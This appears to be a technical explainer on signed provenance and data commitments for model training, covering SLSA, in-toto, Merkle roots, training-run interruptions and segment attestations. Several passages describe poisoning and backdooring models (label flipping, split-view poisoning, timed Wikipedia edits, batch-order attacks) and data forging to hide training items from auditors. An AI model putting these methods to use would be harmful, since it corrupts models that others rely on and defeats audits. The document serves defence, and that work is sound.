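# Provenance attestation for model training and build pipelines

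## Build provenance and what changes when the build is a training run

Provenance attestation is the practice of producing signed, checkable records of the data, code, hardware and settings used to produce a machine learning model. It comes from software security, where engineers developed it to show that the program on a user's machine came from the published source code. A similar need arises when someone downloads a checkpoint (a copy of a model's weights saved during training) from a public hub. The checkpoint comes with a model card, a short document in which the publisher lists the training data and code, and the user needs evidence that the card is true.

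*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) points out that publishers can write what they like on a model card, and readers have to take it at face value. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) makes the same complaint and cites a 2024 audit that found licence-omission rates above 70% on popular dataset-hosting sites. The problem matters more as models multiply and are built from one another. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models on Hugging Face, the best-known hub, and cites research that found the dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked.

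### Digests, signatures and logs

Every scheme for better provenance uses the same few cryptographic tools. One is the digest, a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. A matching digest therefore shows that the bytes have not changed, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. Nesbitt (2026) makes this point in *Signing is for the bad days* to people who think a hash is enough.

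A signer computes a digital signature from a digest and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. An attestation is a signed statement about a file or a machine. Its signer vouches for a claim, such as "this job produced this file", as well as for the bytes.

A Merkle tree lets one digest stand for a large collection. The tree's builder hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the resulting digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. To prove that an item belongs to the collection, its owner supplies the item and the neighbouring digests on the path up to the root, and the checker recomputes the root. For a billion items, the path has about thirty digests, which total less than a kilobyte.

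Transparency logs use such trees to keep a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can remove entries from without detection. The best-known one for software belongs to Sigstore, a free signing service that grew out of the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes, signs, and sends the signature to the log, which returns a Merkle proof that the entry is there. This leaves no long-lived key to steal. The log does not prevent fraudulent signatures, as Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, but it gives the account's real owner a way to discover them.

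Hardware can also sign, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is an isolated area of a processor. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) defines a TEE for this purpose as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Engineers call this statement a "remote attestation", meaning a machine's report on its own state. SLSA's *Software attestations* warns readers not to confuse it with a software attestation, which is a party's statement about a file.

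### Training as a sequence of updates

Training begins with a set of parameters θ₀, usually random numbers, and repeats one operation a very large number of times:

(θₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) = U(θₜ, sₜ, Bₜ, ηₜ)

Here Bₜ is the batch of data for step t, and ηₜ is the settings at that step, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move. The optimizer state sₜ summarizes earlier steps; in the common optimizer Adam, it holds averages of past gradients and of their squares. The update U calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on the batch, then shifts the parameters to reduce that error. After T steps the engineers save θ_T, often together with s_T, as the checkpoint. The claims in a model card cover the whole sequence, meaning the starting point, the code for U, every batch in its order and every change of settings, but a user who downloads the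 weights receives only the final parameters.

### SLSA and in-toto

Software has a similar gap between what a user receives and what produced it, and two frameworks are designed to close it. Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues published the first, in-toto, in 2019. The project owner signs a layout, which lists the steps of the pipeline, the keys that may perform each step, and rules on what each step may take from the previous one. Whoever performs a step records the digests of its inputs and outputs and signs the record. A verifier then checks for an unbroken chain from the source to the file the user received. Nesbitt applies this scheme to the xz backdoor, in which a maintainer of a widely used compression library hid malicious code among the test files in the public repository but put the build script that activated it only in the release archive. If the layout had required the packaging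 step to start from exactly the tagged source, verification would have failed, because the archive contained files that the source did not.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) came from Google in 2021, according to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) now maintains it. Its standard example is SolarWinds, where attackers broke into the build platform and added their code during each build, so reviewing the source would not have exposed the attack. SLSA therefore has the build platform issue signed provenance, and grades platforms in levels by how hard that provenance is to forge. SLSA's documentation describes in-toto as a neutral way to express facts about a supply chain, and SLSA as the layer that specifies which facts a producer has to record.

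An in-toto attestation has three layers. The outer layer is the envelope, which carries the signature; *Agentic process evidence* (2026) names DSSE as the usual format. The envelope contains the statement, which ties the attestation to particular files, called its subjects, and identifies the kind of claim being made. The statement contains the predicate, which is the claim itself. For a checkpoint, the subject would be the digest of the weights file, and the predicate might list the training job, the code version and the digests of the datasets. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, verifiers match subjects purely by digest, so an attestation still applies after a checkpoint is renamed but not after any of its weights are changed.

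### Signing a model and recording how it came about

Signing the finished file is much easier than attesting to how it was made. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed the whole release of Llama 3.1 405B, about 2.3 terabytes, in 32 minutes on one large server. Such a signature lets a user verify that a given publisher released these files and that nobody changed them afterwards, but not how they were produced. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) makes the same distinction for the project's container images, where a signature shows that an image went through the official promotion process but gives no information on its source or build. Liu and Tsai also observe that a dishonest publisher can put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

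One difference is that an attestation can express more than a bare signature. According to SLSA, a bare signature carries a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we made this" or "this passed our tests". In an attestation, the signer states the claim explicitly, so one key can be used for any number of claims.

Valid provenance does not guarantee that a package is safe, as the December 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, shows. The project's own release workflow produced the first malicious releases, so they carried valid and accurate attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those releases had no attestations. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that this difference let investigators tell the two batches apart.

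### Where training departs from compiling

The idea of applying build provenance to models seems to have come from Google (October 2023), which proposed treating a training process as a "build" and the training data as a "dependency", and argued that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning. Meiklejohn and colleagues complete the analogy by matching training code to source code and the trained model to the finished program. The analogy helps locate attacks, because a poisoned dataset enters a model at the same point as a poisoned library enters a program. It is a weaker guide to record-keeping, because training differs from compiling in four respects.

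One change is the size of the inputs. A corpus of fifteen trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, comes to about sixty terabytes at four bytes of text per token. Hashing that much is practical. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 800 seconds to hash a one-terabyte file, and at that rate sixty terabytes would take about thirteen hours. The contents of the provenance record are a bigger problem. SLSA provenance lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis, and an entry doesn't have to include a version, licence or original location. Those omissions are tolerable when hand-written code determines most of what a program does, but less so for a model, because much of its behaviour depends on its training data. Google conceded that SLSA needed further development to describe datasets and pretrained models.

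Training runs also last far longer than builds, and people intervene while they are running. In SLSA's model, a user starts a build with stated parameters, and the platform sets up an environment, runs the steps and issues provenance for the whole build. During a large training run, which lasts weeks, engineers restart from an earlier checkpoint after a hardware fault, lower the learning rate when the error jumps, skip a suspect stretch of data or change the data mixture. Each intervention changes some later batch Bₜ or learning rate ηₜ, so the parameters recorded at launch no longer describe what happened. Google recommended existing hosted build platforms for jobs that don't need GPUs or similar accelerators, a category that excludes practically all large models.

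Training runs are also harder to repeat than software builds. According to figures that Liu and Tsai cite, volunteers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a Linux distribution, and get the same bytes. Anyone who distrusts the publisher can therefore rebuild a package and compare digests. But two training runs with the same data, code and random seed commonly produce different weights, and the second run costs as much as the first. A verifier who cannot reproduce the model must rely much more on whoever signed the record.

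The deepest difference may be that nobody can read a model's weights as source code. SLSA traces an artifact back to its source, which it defines as something that people directly authored or reviewed. It goes no further, which is reasonable for code because people can analyse it. Training code meets that definition but a web crawl does not, and a reviewer could approve every line of the code without finding out what the model learned from the crawl. Google has argued that users need to know a model's history because inspecting the model does not reveal whether someone has planted bad behaviour in it. That seems right, but the history consists largely of text that no person has read, so even a perfect record of it would leave a good deal unknown about how the model behaves. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) concede in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that integrity checks alone cannot rule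 out backdoors.

### Who might be lying

A record's usefulness depends on whom the user suspects. Five parties could falsify a checkpoint or its history, and no single method protects against all of them.

| Party | What that party could do | Methods that help |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Upload a doctored model with a stolen login; poison a library or dataset | Signatures and transparency logs; provenance that lists the inputs |
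| Storage hub | Serve different bytes from those the publisher uploaded | Checking the signature after download |
| Cloud operator | Tamper with the job, or take the signing keys | Attestation by the hardware |
| Insider at the trainer | Change data or code during the run; release a model in the company's name | Isolated build platforms; data commitments; transparency logs |
| The trainer itself | Sign a false record | Replay audits; proofs of training; in part, hardware attestation |

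Several of these are more than hypothetical. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, and note that some maintainers there have access to hundreds of models. They also cite an insider case at ByteDance, which fired an intern for interfering with a training run, according to press reports from October 2024. Signing the resulting model would not have exposed the interference, because the company would have signed whatever model the run produced. A draft SLSA track on build environments describes hosted build platforms as attractive targets because they have access to signing secrets, and adds that large cloud providers are not immune to compromise.

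The trainer is the hardest party to guard against, because it writes the record and usually controls the key. SLSA explicitly does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and it offers no remedy against them for closed-source products. This gap matters little to a user who trusts a laboratory but distrusts the hub that hosts its files. A regulator checking the laboratory's own declaration, however, cannot rely on SLSA alone and needs evidence the laboratory could not have fabricated.

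### From the 2023 proposal to 2026

Google released its proposal together with signing tools and experimental SLSA support for smaller models. Signing progressed faster than SLSA support, though from a low base. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) records that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 still called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its claimed authors. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a stable library for this purpose, built jointly by Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* still described provenance for machine learning workflows as "a future step" at that point. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that enforcing the signature check when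 a server downloads a model is still manual. On Hugging Face, fewer than 2% of models used the hub's older signing feature, according to studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

Provenance itself lags behind. Tan and colleagues found in March 2026 that developers rarely bind claims about training cryptographically to the model file, and judged that SLSA and Sigstore largely do not cover where data came from or how models evolve. In October 2026, Sun and Evans, two security researchers at Dell, told an OpenSSF conference that SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials (lists of a program's components) still do not cover models. They listed fragmented lineage, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models and pipeline histories that someone could alter without trace. Their own remedy partly supports Google's position, since it combines existing parts, including SLSA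 and Sigstore, into a working chain of custody. But they also had to write adapters to turn the logs of ordinary training tools into signed evidence.

A month later Nierbeck and Goodyear described a new record type in Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project for dataset metadata. A producer can use it to list a model's training datasets with token counts and shares, and to label the disclosure complete, partial or undisclosed. Sourcelume gives such claims a common format and a stable address so that others can look them up and compare them, but it does not check whether they are true.

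## Committing to the training data before the run starts

A producer can fill in a Sourcelume record months after a training run, when it knows which datasets have become embarrassing. With a data commitment, the trainer must declare the training data before the run begins, by publishing a single digest that depends on every byte of it. The commitment fixes which bytes the trainer declared, and when. It does not show that training used only those bytes, that they are harmless, or that the trainer obtained them lawfully.

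### From loose files to a logged root

The trainer first freezes the files by copying them to read-only storage. Compressed files need care because compressing the same text twice can produce different bytes. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the coalition behind a provenance standard for photographs and video, handles this by listing the compressed file as an ingredient of the uncompressed one.

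Next, the trainer splits the data into chunks and hashes each one. Hashing in chunks lets many machines share the work and lets a checker verify part of the corpus, whereas a single digest would require reading all of it.

The digests go into a data manifest, a list that also gives the source, licence and processing step for each file. The entry for a file of web text might name the crawl and its date, the terms of use, and the digest of the script that stripped out the HTML. These fields should be hashed too, or the trainer could later change a licence without changing the commitment. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) hash all three fields together with each training example.

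The trainer then builds a Merkle tree over the entries. Anyone recomputing the root needs the same conventions, including the order of the entries and their exact byte encoding. The trainer signs the root and enters it in a transparency log, which adds a timestamp the trainer does not control. When the job starts, the loading code recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed root.

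*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) builds a small version of this for a model that identifies vehicles by sound. Each leaf is a hash of the recording's identifier, its label, and the digests of the audio and feature files. The label matters most, because relabelling 48 of about 182 truck recordings as cars, half a percent of the training data, made the model mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. A test of overall accuracy would miss the change. Comparing roots catches it if the tampering happens after the root is computed. If the annotator flips the labels beforehand, the trainer commits to the flipped labels and every later check passes.

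### The arithmetic for a large corpus

A 60 TB corpus of fifteen trillion tokens divides into about 234,000 files ("shards") of 256 MB. One processor core working at 1 GB per second hashes them in about 17 hours, and many cores can share the work. The digests occupy only 7.5 MB. The tree needs 18 levels, because 17 levels hold only 131,072 leaves (2¹⁷), while 18 hold 262,144 (2¹⁸).

To confirm that a shard belongs to the committed corpus, an auditor gets the shard and 18 neighbouring digests from the trainer and recomputes the signed root from them. The digests are 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes in total.

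Although the proof is tiny, checking it requires the whole shard, so a novelist who asks about one short story would have to receive 256 MB of other people's text to check the answer. Continuing the tree inside each shard, down to single documents, solves this. If a document averages 1,000 tokens, the corpus holds fifteen billion documents, the tree needs 34 levels, and a proof grows to 1,088 bytes. The document digests take up 480 GB, under one percent of the corpus, which seems reasonable for being able to answer questions about individual documents.

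### Why a manifest written afterwards is weak

A trainer who writes the manifest after the run can leave out a dataset, and an auditor will not find the omission by inspecting the weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia et al., 2021) showed that two datasets with no items in common can lead to practically the same weights. This can happen because each training step moves the parameters by an average over a batch, and quite different batches can have nearly the same average.

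This makes a more elaborate lie possible, called data forging. The trainer takes a genuine log of the run's checkpoints and batches and finds every batch that contains the item it wants to hide. For each one, it samples many replacement batches from the rest of the data and keeps the one whose update lands closest to the recorded checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) presents a similar result as a defence for model owners, who can answer an accusation by showing that the same model could have come from data without the disputed item. The accuser has little evidence to counter this. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data, cannot give reliable evidence because nobody can bound its rate of false accusations.

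Forging is harder than the early papers suggested. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the result of a training step varies when someone honestly repeats it. They found that existing forgeries miss the recorded checkpoint by far more than this variation, often by several orders of magnitude. They also conjecture that finding an exact forgery may be computationally infeasible even for very simple models. A verifier who recomputes the step and sets a sensible tolerance will therefore catch existing forgeries, but doing so requires the intermediate checkpoints, the data and suitable hardware, and most readers of a manifest have none of these.

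Committing early takes much less work, but the commitment has to cover both the dataset and the batch order. A root over the dataset alone does not prevent forging, because the trainer can still swap in other items from the same committed corpus. Committing to the batch order as well fixes the contents of every batch.

A trainer could also log ten different manifests before the run and later produce whichever one suits it. The log entry therefore has to name the run it belongs to, and an auditor should ask to see every entry made with the trainer's keys. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tie the data to the run itself. They hash every item, append a 32-bit number of the trainer's choosing, and hash the whole string to obtain the random seed:

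s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

where ∘ means joining end to end. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document gives a completely different order, which would no longer match the saved checkpoints, since a model at each checkpoint shows traces of what it has just read. The number s_rand lets an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data. It also leaves a dishonest one about four billion orders to try, but that is a negligible share of the possible orders of a large corpus.

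Committing to a dataset does not stop a trainer from feeding the model additional files. A Merkle root binds the trainer only to the dataset it committed to, so *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) overstates the guarantee when it says the root "cryptographically binds the trainer to the exact dataset used". Detecting undeclared data takes other methods, such as re-running parts of the training.

### Raw documents or tokenized shards

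Text passes through several forms before a model trains on it, and the trainer has to choose which to commit to. Outsiders can use raw documents. A newspaper can hash its own article and ask for a proof, and a regulator can read the documents. The training job, however, reads tokenized shards, which contain many documents converted to integers and packed together. A commitment to those shards lets the loading code check exactly what it is about to use, but the newspaper cannot recognise its article in them.

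Committing to both forms solves this only if the two roots are connected by a signed record that a program with a given digest produced the shards from the raw data. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) generates such records automatically. Its software hashes every input and output of a processing stage, runs the stage inside a TEE, and signs the result with a key created there.

Spot checks can connect the shards to their source documents with less computation. An auditor can pick shards at random, tokenize the matching documents again and compare digests, which should match because the same program always turns the same text into the same integers. If one percent of the shards were false, a sample of 300 would miss them all with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The sample would be 77 GB, roughly a thousandth of the corpus.

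### Order, weights and seed

Poisoning is a second reason, besides forging, to commit to the batch order. Thudi and colleagues describe work by Ilia Shumailov and others in which an attacker who changed only the order of clean training data could slow or stop learning, or teach the model behaviour that appears nowhere in the data. C2PA also counts tampering with the order as a way to poison a model.

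A trainer can commit to the order indirectly, by publishing the seed and the shuffling code. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that someone else carries out, the model's owner publishes the roots of the initial model and the dataset, the training rules, the number of steps and the information needed for replay. Both sides can then reconstruct the batch schedule before training starts. However, the same seed may give a different order under another version of the loading code. Writing the order out in full avoids this and requires only modest storage. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the corpus contains about 1.8 billion sequences, and listing their positions at four bytes each takes 7.3 GB.

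Sampling weights also need to be committed before the run starts. Training runs rarely use every source equally often; a run may go through an encyclopaedia four times and use a tenth of a web crawl. Two runs with the same dataset root but different sampling weights can produce noticeably different models, so a manifest without these weights omits a large part of the training recipe.

### Private data and proofs of absence

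A plain digest protects a private document poorly if its contents are easy to guess. Someone who suspects that a standard medical form is in the corpus can fill in every plausible name and date, hash each version and look for a match. The usual protection is a salt, a random string that the trainer hashes together with the document and keeps secret. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* explains that the salt hides the contents while the hash function still prevents the trainer from substituting different contents. *Trust but Verify* (2021), on privacy in transport data, puts a salt in every leaf, so that a proof about one item reveals nothing about the others. Salts also help with deletion, because once the trainer erases a document and its salt, nobody can match the digest left in the tree to anything.

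Some people want evidence that their work is not in the corpus. An ordinary Merkle tree gives no short proof of this, but a tree with sorted leaves does. In the method that *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) describes, the prover supplies the paths for the two records on either side of where the missing item would be. Suppose the digest of a news article begins with 7c3a. The trainer shows one leaf that begins with 7c39 and another that begins with 7c3b, and their paths prove that the two are adjacent. In the document tree above, the two paths total at most 2,176 bytes.

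The argument holds only if the whole tree is sorted. A dishonest trainer could place the article's digest out of order and still show the two neighbours, so an auditor has to check the order of all fifteen billion leaves at least once. Salting is also a problem, because an outsider needs a document's salt to work out where it would sit, and a missing document has none. *Zk-SNARK for String Match* (2025) points to a more complex construction that solves both problems. In it, an item's hash determines its place in the tree, and the prover can show that the place is empty without revealing anything about the rest of the tree.

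Even a sound proof of absence covers only one exact sequence of bytes. The same article with a different footer, or with curly instead of straight quotation marks, has an unrelated digest. A publisher could therefore receive valid proofs for every file it owns while the model trained on copies from other websites. A trainer could cause this deliberately by adding a space to each document. Hashing a simplified version of the text, without capitals or punctuation, would handle trivial differences. Hashing overlapping passages would catch partial copies, but it multiplies the number of leaves. Neither method would catch translations or paraphrases. Absence proofs are therefore much weaker than inclusion proofs in practice. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a full record of the training steps cannot formally prove that a given item was absent.

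### Links, filters and data that does not exist yet

Some well-known datasets are lists of web addresses, and a digest of such a list fixes the addresses but not the content they serve. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its content, which is called split-view poisoning. In joint guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies estimate that gaining control of enough of a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the image collection COYO-700M. They advise curators to publish a hash of every item, and users to discard any item that does not match its hash. This works, but it also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized, so the usable dataset shrinks over time.

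Hashes can't detect bad content that is already in the official copy, because every later download will match the published digest. For example, Wikipedia takes its snapshots at known times, so an attacker who edits pages just beforehand can get the edits into the snapshot before volunteers revert them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

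A more ordinary failure occurs when a trainer filters the corpus after committing to it. The trainer may commit in January, then remove duplicates, low-quality pages and test questions before starting the run in March. The root still describes January's files, so an inclusion proof for a document shows only that the trainer once held it. The trainer can fix this by committing again after the last filter and logging a signed record of the filtering, preferably with a list of the rejected documents. Filters inside the loading code, such as one that drops sequences above a certain length during the run, are easier to overlook.

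Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because the current model generates the training data during the run, so nobody can hash it beforehand. The model produces answers, called rollouts, a scoring program rates them, and the next update depends on the ratings. Synthetic text that another model writes during the run can't be hashed beforehand either, but the trainer can freeze synthetic text prepared earlier like any other file. Choi and colleagues extend their method to datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each, as long as every dataset is complete before training on it begins and is too large for the trainer to search through the possible orders. They state that the method does not cover online or reinforcement learning.

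What remains possible is a commitment in two parts. Before the run, the trainer can commit to everything that shapes the rollouts, including the prompts, the scoring program, the sampling settings and the starting checkpoint. During the run it can hash each batch of rollouts before the corresponding update and chain the results:

Rₖ = H(Rₖ₋₁ ∘ root of batch k ∘ digest of the checkpoint that produced it)

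Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so the trainer cannot rewrite batch 500 without changing every value after it. Ten thousand updates add 320 KB of chain values, and the trainer can send the latest value to a transparency log every few minutes. The chain still gives less assurance than a commitment made in advance, because a trainer could generate a hundred rollouts for each prompt, keep the eight it prefers and commit only to those, and the chain would look normal.

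### Tools that already exist

Existing software can do most of the hashing. Kautz's 2024 conference talk, *Guardians of the Dataverse*, presented Terrapin, an open-source tool that cuts a dataset into 2 MB chunks and hashes each with SHA-256. It stores the digests in a file and repeats the process on that file until one digest remains. A petabyte of data produces 16 GB of digests, then 256 KB, then 32 bytes. To check one gigabyte from the middle of the dataset, a user downloads about 2.3 MB of digests in addition to the data. A binary tree would require a much smaller download of digests, but Terrapin's tree has only three layers.

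DVC (Data Version Control) tracks datasets alongside code so that teams can recover the exact data behind an old experiment. It identifies most files by their MD5 hash, but researchers have known since 2004 how to make two files with the same MD5 hash. MD5 is adequate for detecting accidental changes, but a malicious supplier could prepare a clean file and a poisoned one with matching hashes, then swap in the poisoned one after the review. For some files in cloud storage, DVC instead records an ETag, a version label assigned by the storage server, so the check is only as trustworthy as that server. lakeFS offers similar version control for large data stores, but Spoczynski and colleagues object that it serves the team running the store and gives later users of the data no way to verify it.

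OpenSSF's model-signing format is closer to what an outsider needs. A single signed manifest lists the digest of every file in a release, including any datasets. A talk at SciPy 2025, a scientific computing conference, proposed using the format for datasets.

| Tool | What it hashes | Usual digest | Main limit as a data commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrapin | 2 MB chunks | SHA-256 | Holds no sources or licences |
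| DVC | Whole files | MD5, or a server's ETag | Weak against deliberate substitution |
| OpenSSF model signing | Whole files | SHA-256 | Its fields for extra information are still planned |
| C2PA manifests | Files or whole partitions | SHA-256 | Dataset files need a separate manifest file |

In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif criticizes Sigstore, as Tan and colleagues do, for not covering where training data came from. Sharif adds that common bill-of-materials formats describe a model's lineage without verifying it cryptographically. Kautz suggests using in-toto to link the data to the run. The training step's signed record would name Terrapin's final digest as its input, identifying a petabyte of data in 32 bytes.

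## Isolated builders and training jobs that people intervene in

A signed record that names the committed data is only as trustworthy as the build platform that wrote it. SLSA's build levels, which grade such platforms, suit short jobs that nobody touches after launch. Engineers intervene throughout large training runs, so a trainer must either forbid interventions or find a way to record them.

### The build levels in version 1.2

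SLSA distinguishes the tenant, who submits a job and decides what it does, from the control plane, which starts the job and writes the provenance. SLSA treats tenants as untrusted and the administrators who run the control plane as trusted. On a training cluster, the tenant would be the research team, and the control plane would be the job scheduler plus a signing service.

| Level | What SLSA requires | What a training cluster would need |
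|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, even if unsigned | A launcher that automatically records the checkpoint's digest, the code version and the settings |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | A signing service outside the research team's control |
| Build L3 | The job can neither reach the signing key nor influence other jobs | A key that never touches the training machines, a clean environment for each job, and a record of all remote interaction |

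L1 catches mistakes such as releasing the wrong checkpoint, but anyone can forge the record. L2 deters people who have something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. But SLSA sets no minimum strength at this level for the controls that stop tenants from altering provenance. A tenant's job can also supply the digest of its own output, which adds little risk because the job could write any file as its output anyway.

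L3 is much harder for a training cluster. Every job has to start in a fresh environment on every machine it uses. A job must not leave anything behind that affects later jobs, or plant false entries in a shared cache of preprocessed data or compiled code. The platform also must not offer services that allow remote influence unless the provenance captures every such interaction as an external parameter, SLSA's term for an input the tenant chose. A shell session on a training machine is one such interaction, so L3 allows engineers to intervene only if the provenance includes what they did, which is demanding for a run that lasts two months.

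Even L3 doesn't restrict what a job can download, and the dependency list remains best-effort, so a job could fetch undeclared training data from the internet and still qualify.

### Hermetic and reproducible builds

A hermetic build closes that gap. The tenant declares all of the build's inputs beforehand, and the build runs without network access. A hermetic training job could read only the committed data, the declared code and the declared starting checkpoint. Its machines would still exchange gradients with each other, but nothing could arrive from outside the cluster.

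The first drafts of SLSA had four levels, and the *Requirements* page from that period required hermetic builds at the highest. Level 4 builds also had to be "parameterless", meaning that users could choose only the source and the entry point. They had to be reproducible too, giving bit-for-bit identical output from identical inputs, unless the producer could justify an exception. Version 1.0 dropped Level 4. The SLSA project explained that hermetic builds and some other requirements were likely to change in incompatible ways, and that a small, stable release was more valuable. Version 1.2, the current version, mentions hermetic and reproducible builds only as candidates for a future Build L4. It allows independent rebuilding as one way to meet the existing requirements but does not require it.

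Strict reproducibility would have excluded most large models, and a ban on parameters would have excluded any run whose learning rate someone sets by hand. The loss of the hermetic requirement matters more because most training jobs could have met it. A cluster can block internet access even if its arithmetic never repeats exactly. The main exceptions would be jobs that need live outside services, such as training a model to search the web.

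### How often large runs stop and change

Published training reports describe runs that are not much like a sealed build. *OPT* (2022) covers a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers a run with about sixteen times as many GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for two production runs, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a more recent Meta job.

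| Run | GPUs | Period | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 2 months | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones |
| Llama 3 405B | About 16,000 | 54 days | 466, of which 419 were unexpected |
| ByteDance, over 70B parameters | 9,600 | 3 months | 175, including 20 manual restarts to change code or data |
| ByteDance, over 200B parameters | 9,600 | 1 month | 125, including 31 such manual restarts |
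| Meta, 2026 | About 32,000 | Not stated | 678 unexpected |

The Llama 3 run stopped every 2.8 hours on average. Hardware caused most of the unexpected stops, and automation handled nearly all of them, with only three needing significant manual work. Deliberate changes are also common. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to adjust code or data across all of ByteDance's training jobs in three months, or 17.3% of all incidents. Many of these changes made training faster. By the end, the smaller ByteDance run used its hardware 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start and the larger one 1.58 times, gains that would have been lost if the code had been frozen at launch.

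Other interventions change what the model learns. When the loss (the model's error on its current batch) diverged, the OPT team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes going back to the last checkpoint before a sudden spike in the loss and skipping the next billion tokens. Falcon's training data therefore differed from what was planned.

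The fullest recent account is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. During pretraining, the team rolled the largest model back past its latest checkpoint 40 times. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training. At one point the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and recovered only after returning to an earlier one. Partway through, the team also changed the data mixture and discarded the optimizer state. An automatic monitor triggers many of the restarts, so its rules also affect the model's history. For its previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), the team used automatic rollbacks only for wide spikes, reasoning that narrow ones often correct themselves.

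The step numbers in a training run's log may not form a single sequence. In *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on a 120-billion-parameter model, the log runs to step 3,009 and then restarts from step 2,909 because a storage error corrupted the later checkpoint.

### AIBoMGen, a platform without interventions

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which nobody can intervene in a training job. The name refers to a bill of materials for an AI model. Users have no shell and cannot submit code. They use a locked-down interface to upload a dataset, a model file and parameters such as the number of epochs (passes through the data).

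A scheduler gives the job to a worker machine, which trains the model inside a fixed container, a packaged software environment that the platform's operators prepared. The worker records the environment and settings, hashes the inputs and outputs, and puts the digests into a signed in-toto record. It then writes the bill of materials and signs it with the platform's key. Anyone can submit the record and a file to the platform to check that the signatures are valid and the digests match. The user never writes any part of the evidence, so the platform acts as a neutral observer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service.

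In tests on a computer with one consumer GPU, training took from 13 seconds for five epochs to 231 seconds for 100. Creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds in every case, so the overhead fell from 3% to under 0.2%. These timings are a poor guide to large models, because the test varied the number of epochs while hashing time depends on the size of the files.

The platform runs only pre-approved TensorFlow workflows, for classification and regression on tables and images. Vandendriessche and colleagues considered recording work in ordinary programming notebooks but decided that they would miss some steps. They argue that a user who could run arbitrary code on a worker could falsify the record. Even an uploaded model file can carry hidden code, which the platform tries to contain with safe loading and an unprivileged container. An attacker who escaped the container could still compromise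 the process, and a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass every check. Vandendriessche and colleagues present the platform as a proof of concept and suggest that trusted hardware could eventually let users run their own code.

ByteDance's engineers could have used such a platform only if its operators vetted a new workflow for every code change. But the smaller ByteDance run had 20 manual changes in three months, which a team could review.

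### Attesting one segment at a time

A trainer can treat a long run as a chain of short builds, or segments. A new segment starts whenever the job restarts or someone changes the code, settings or data schedule. For each segment, the platform signs an attestation with the digests of the starting and ending checkpoints, the code, the settings and the range of batches. The starting digest must match that of a checkpoint from an earlier segment. Checkpoints must include the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generators, since a change to any of them would alter later training.

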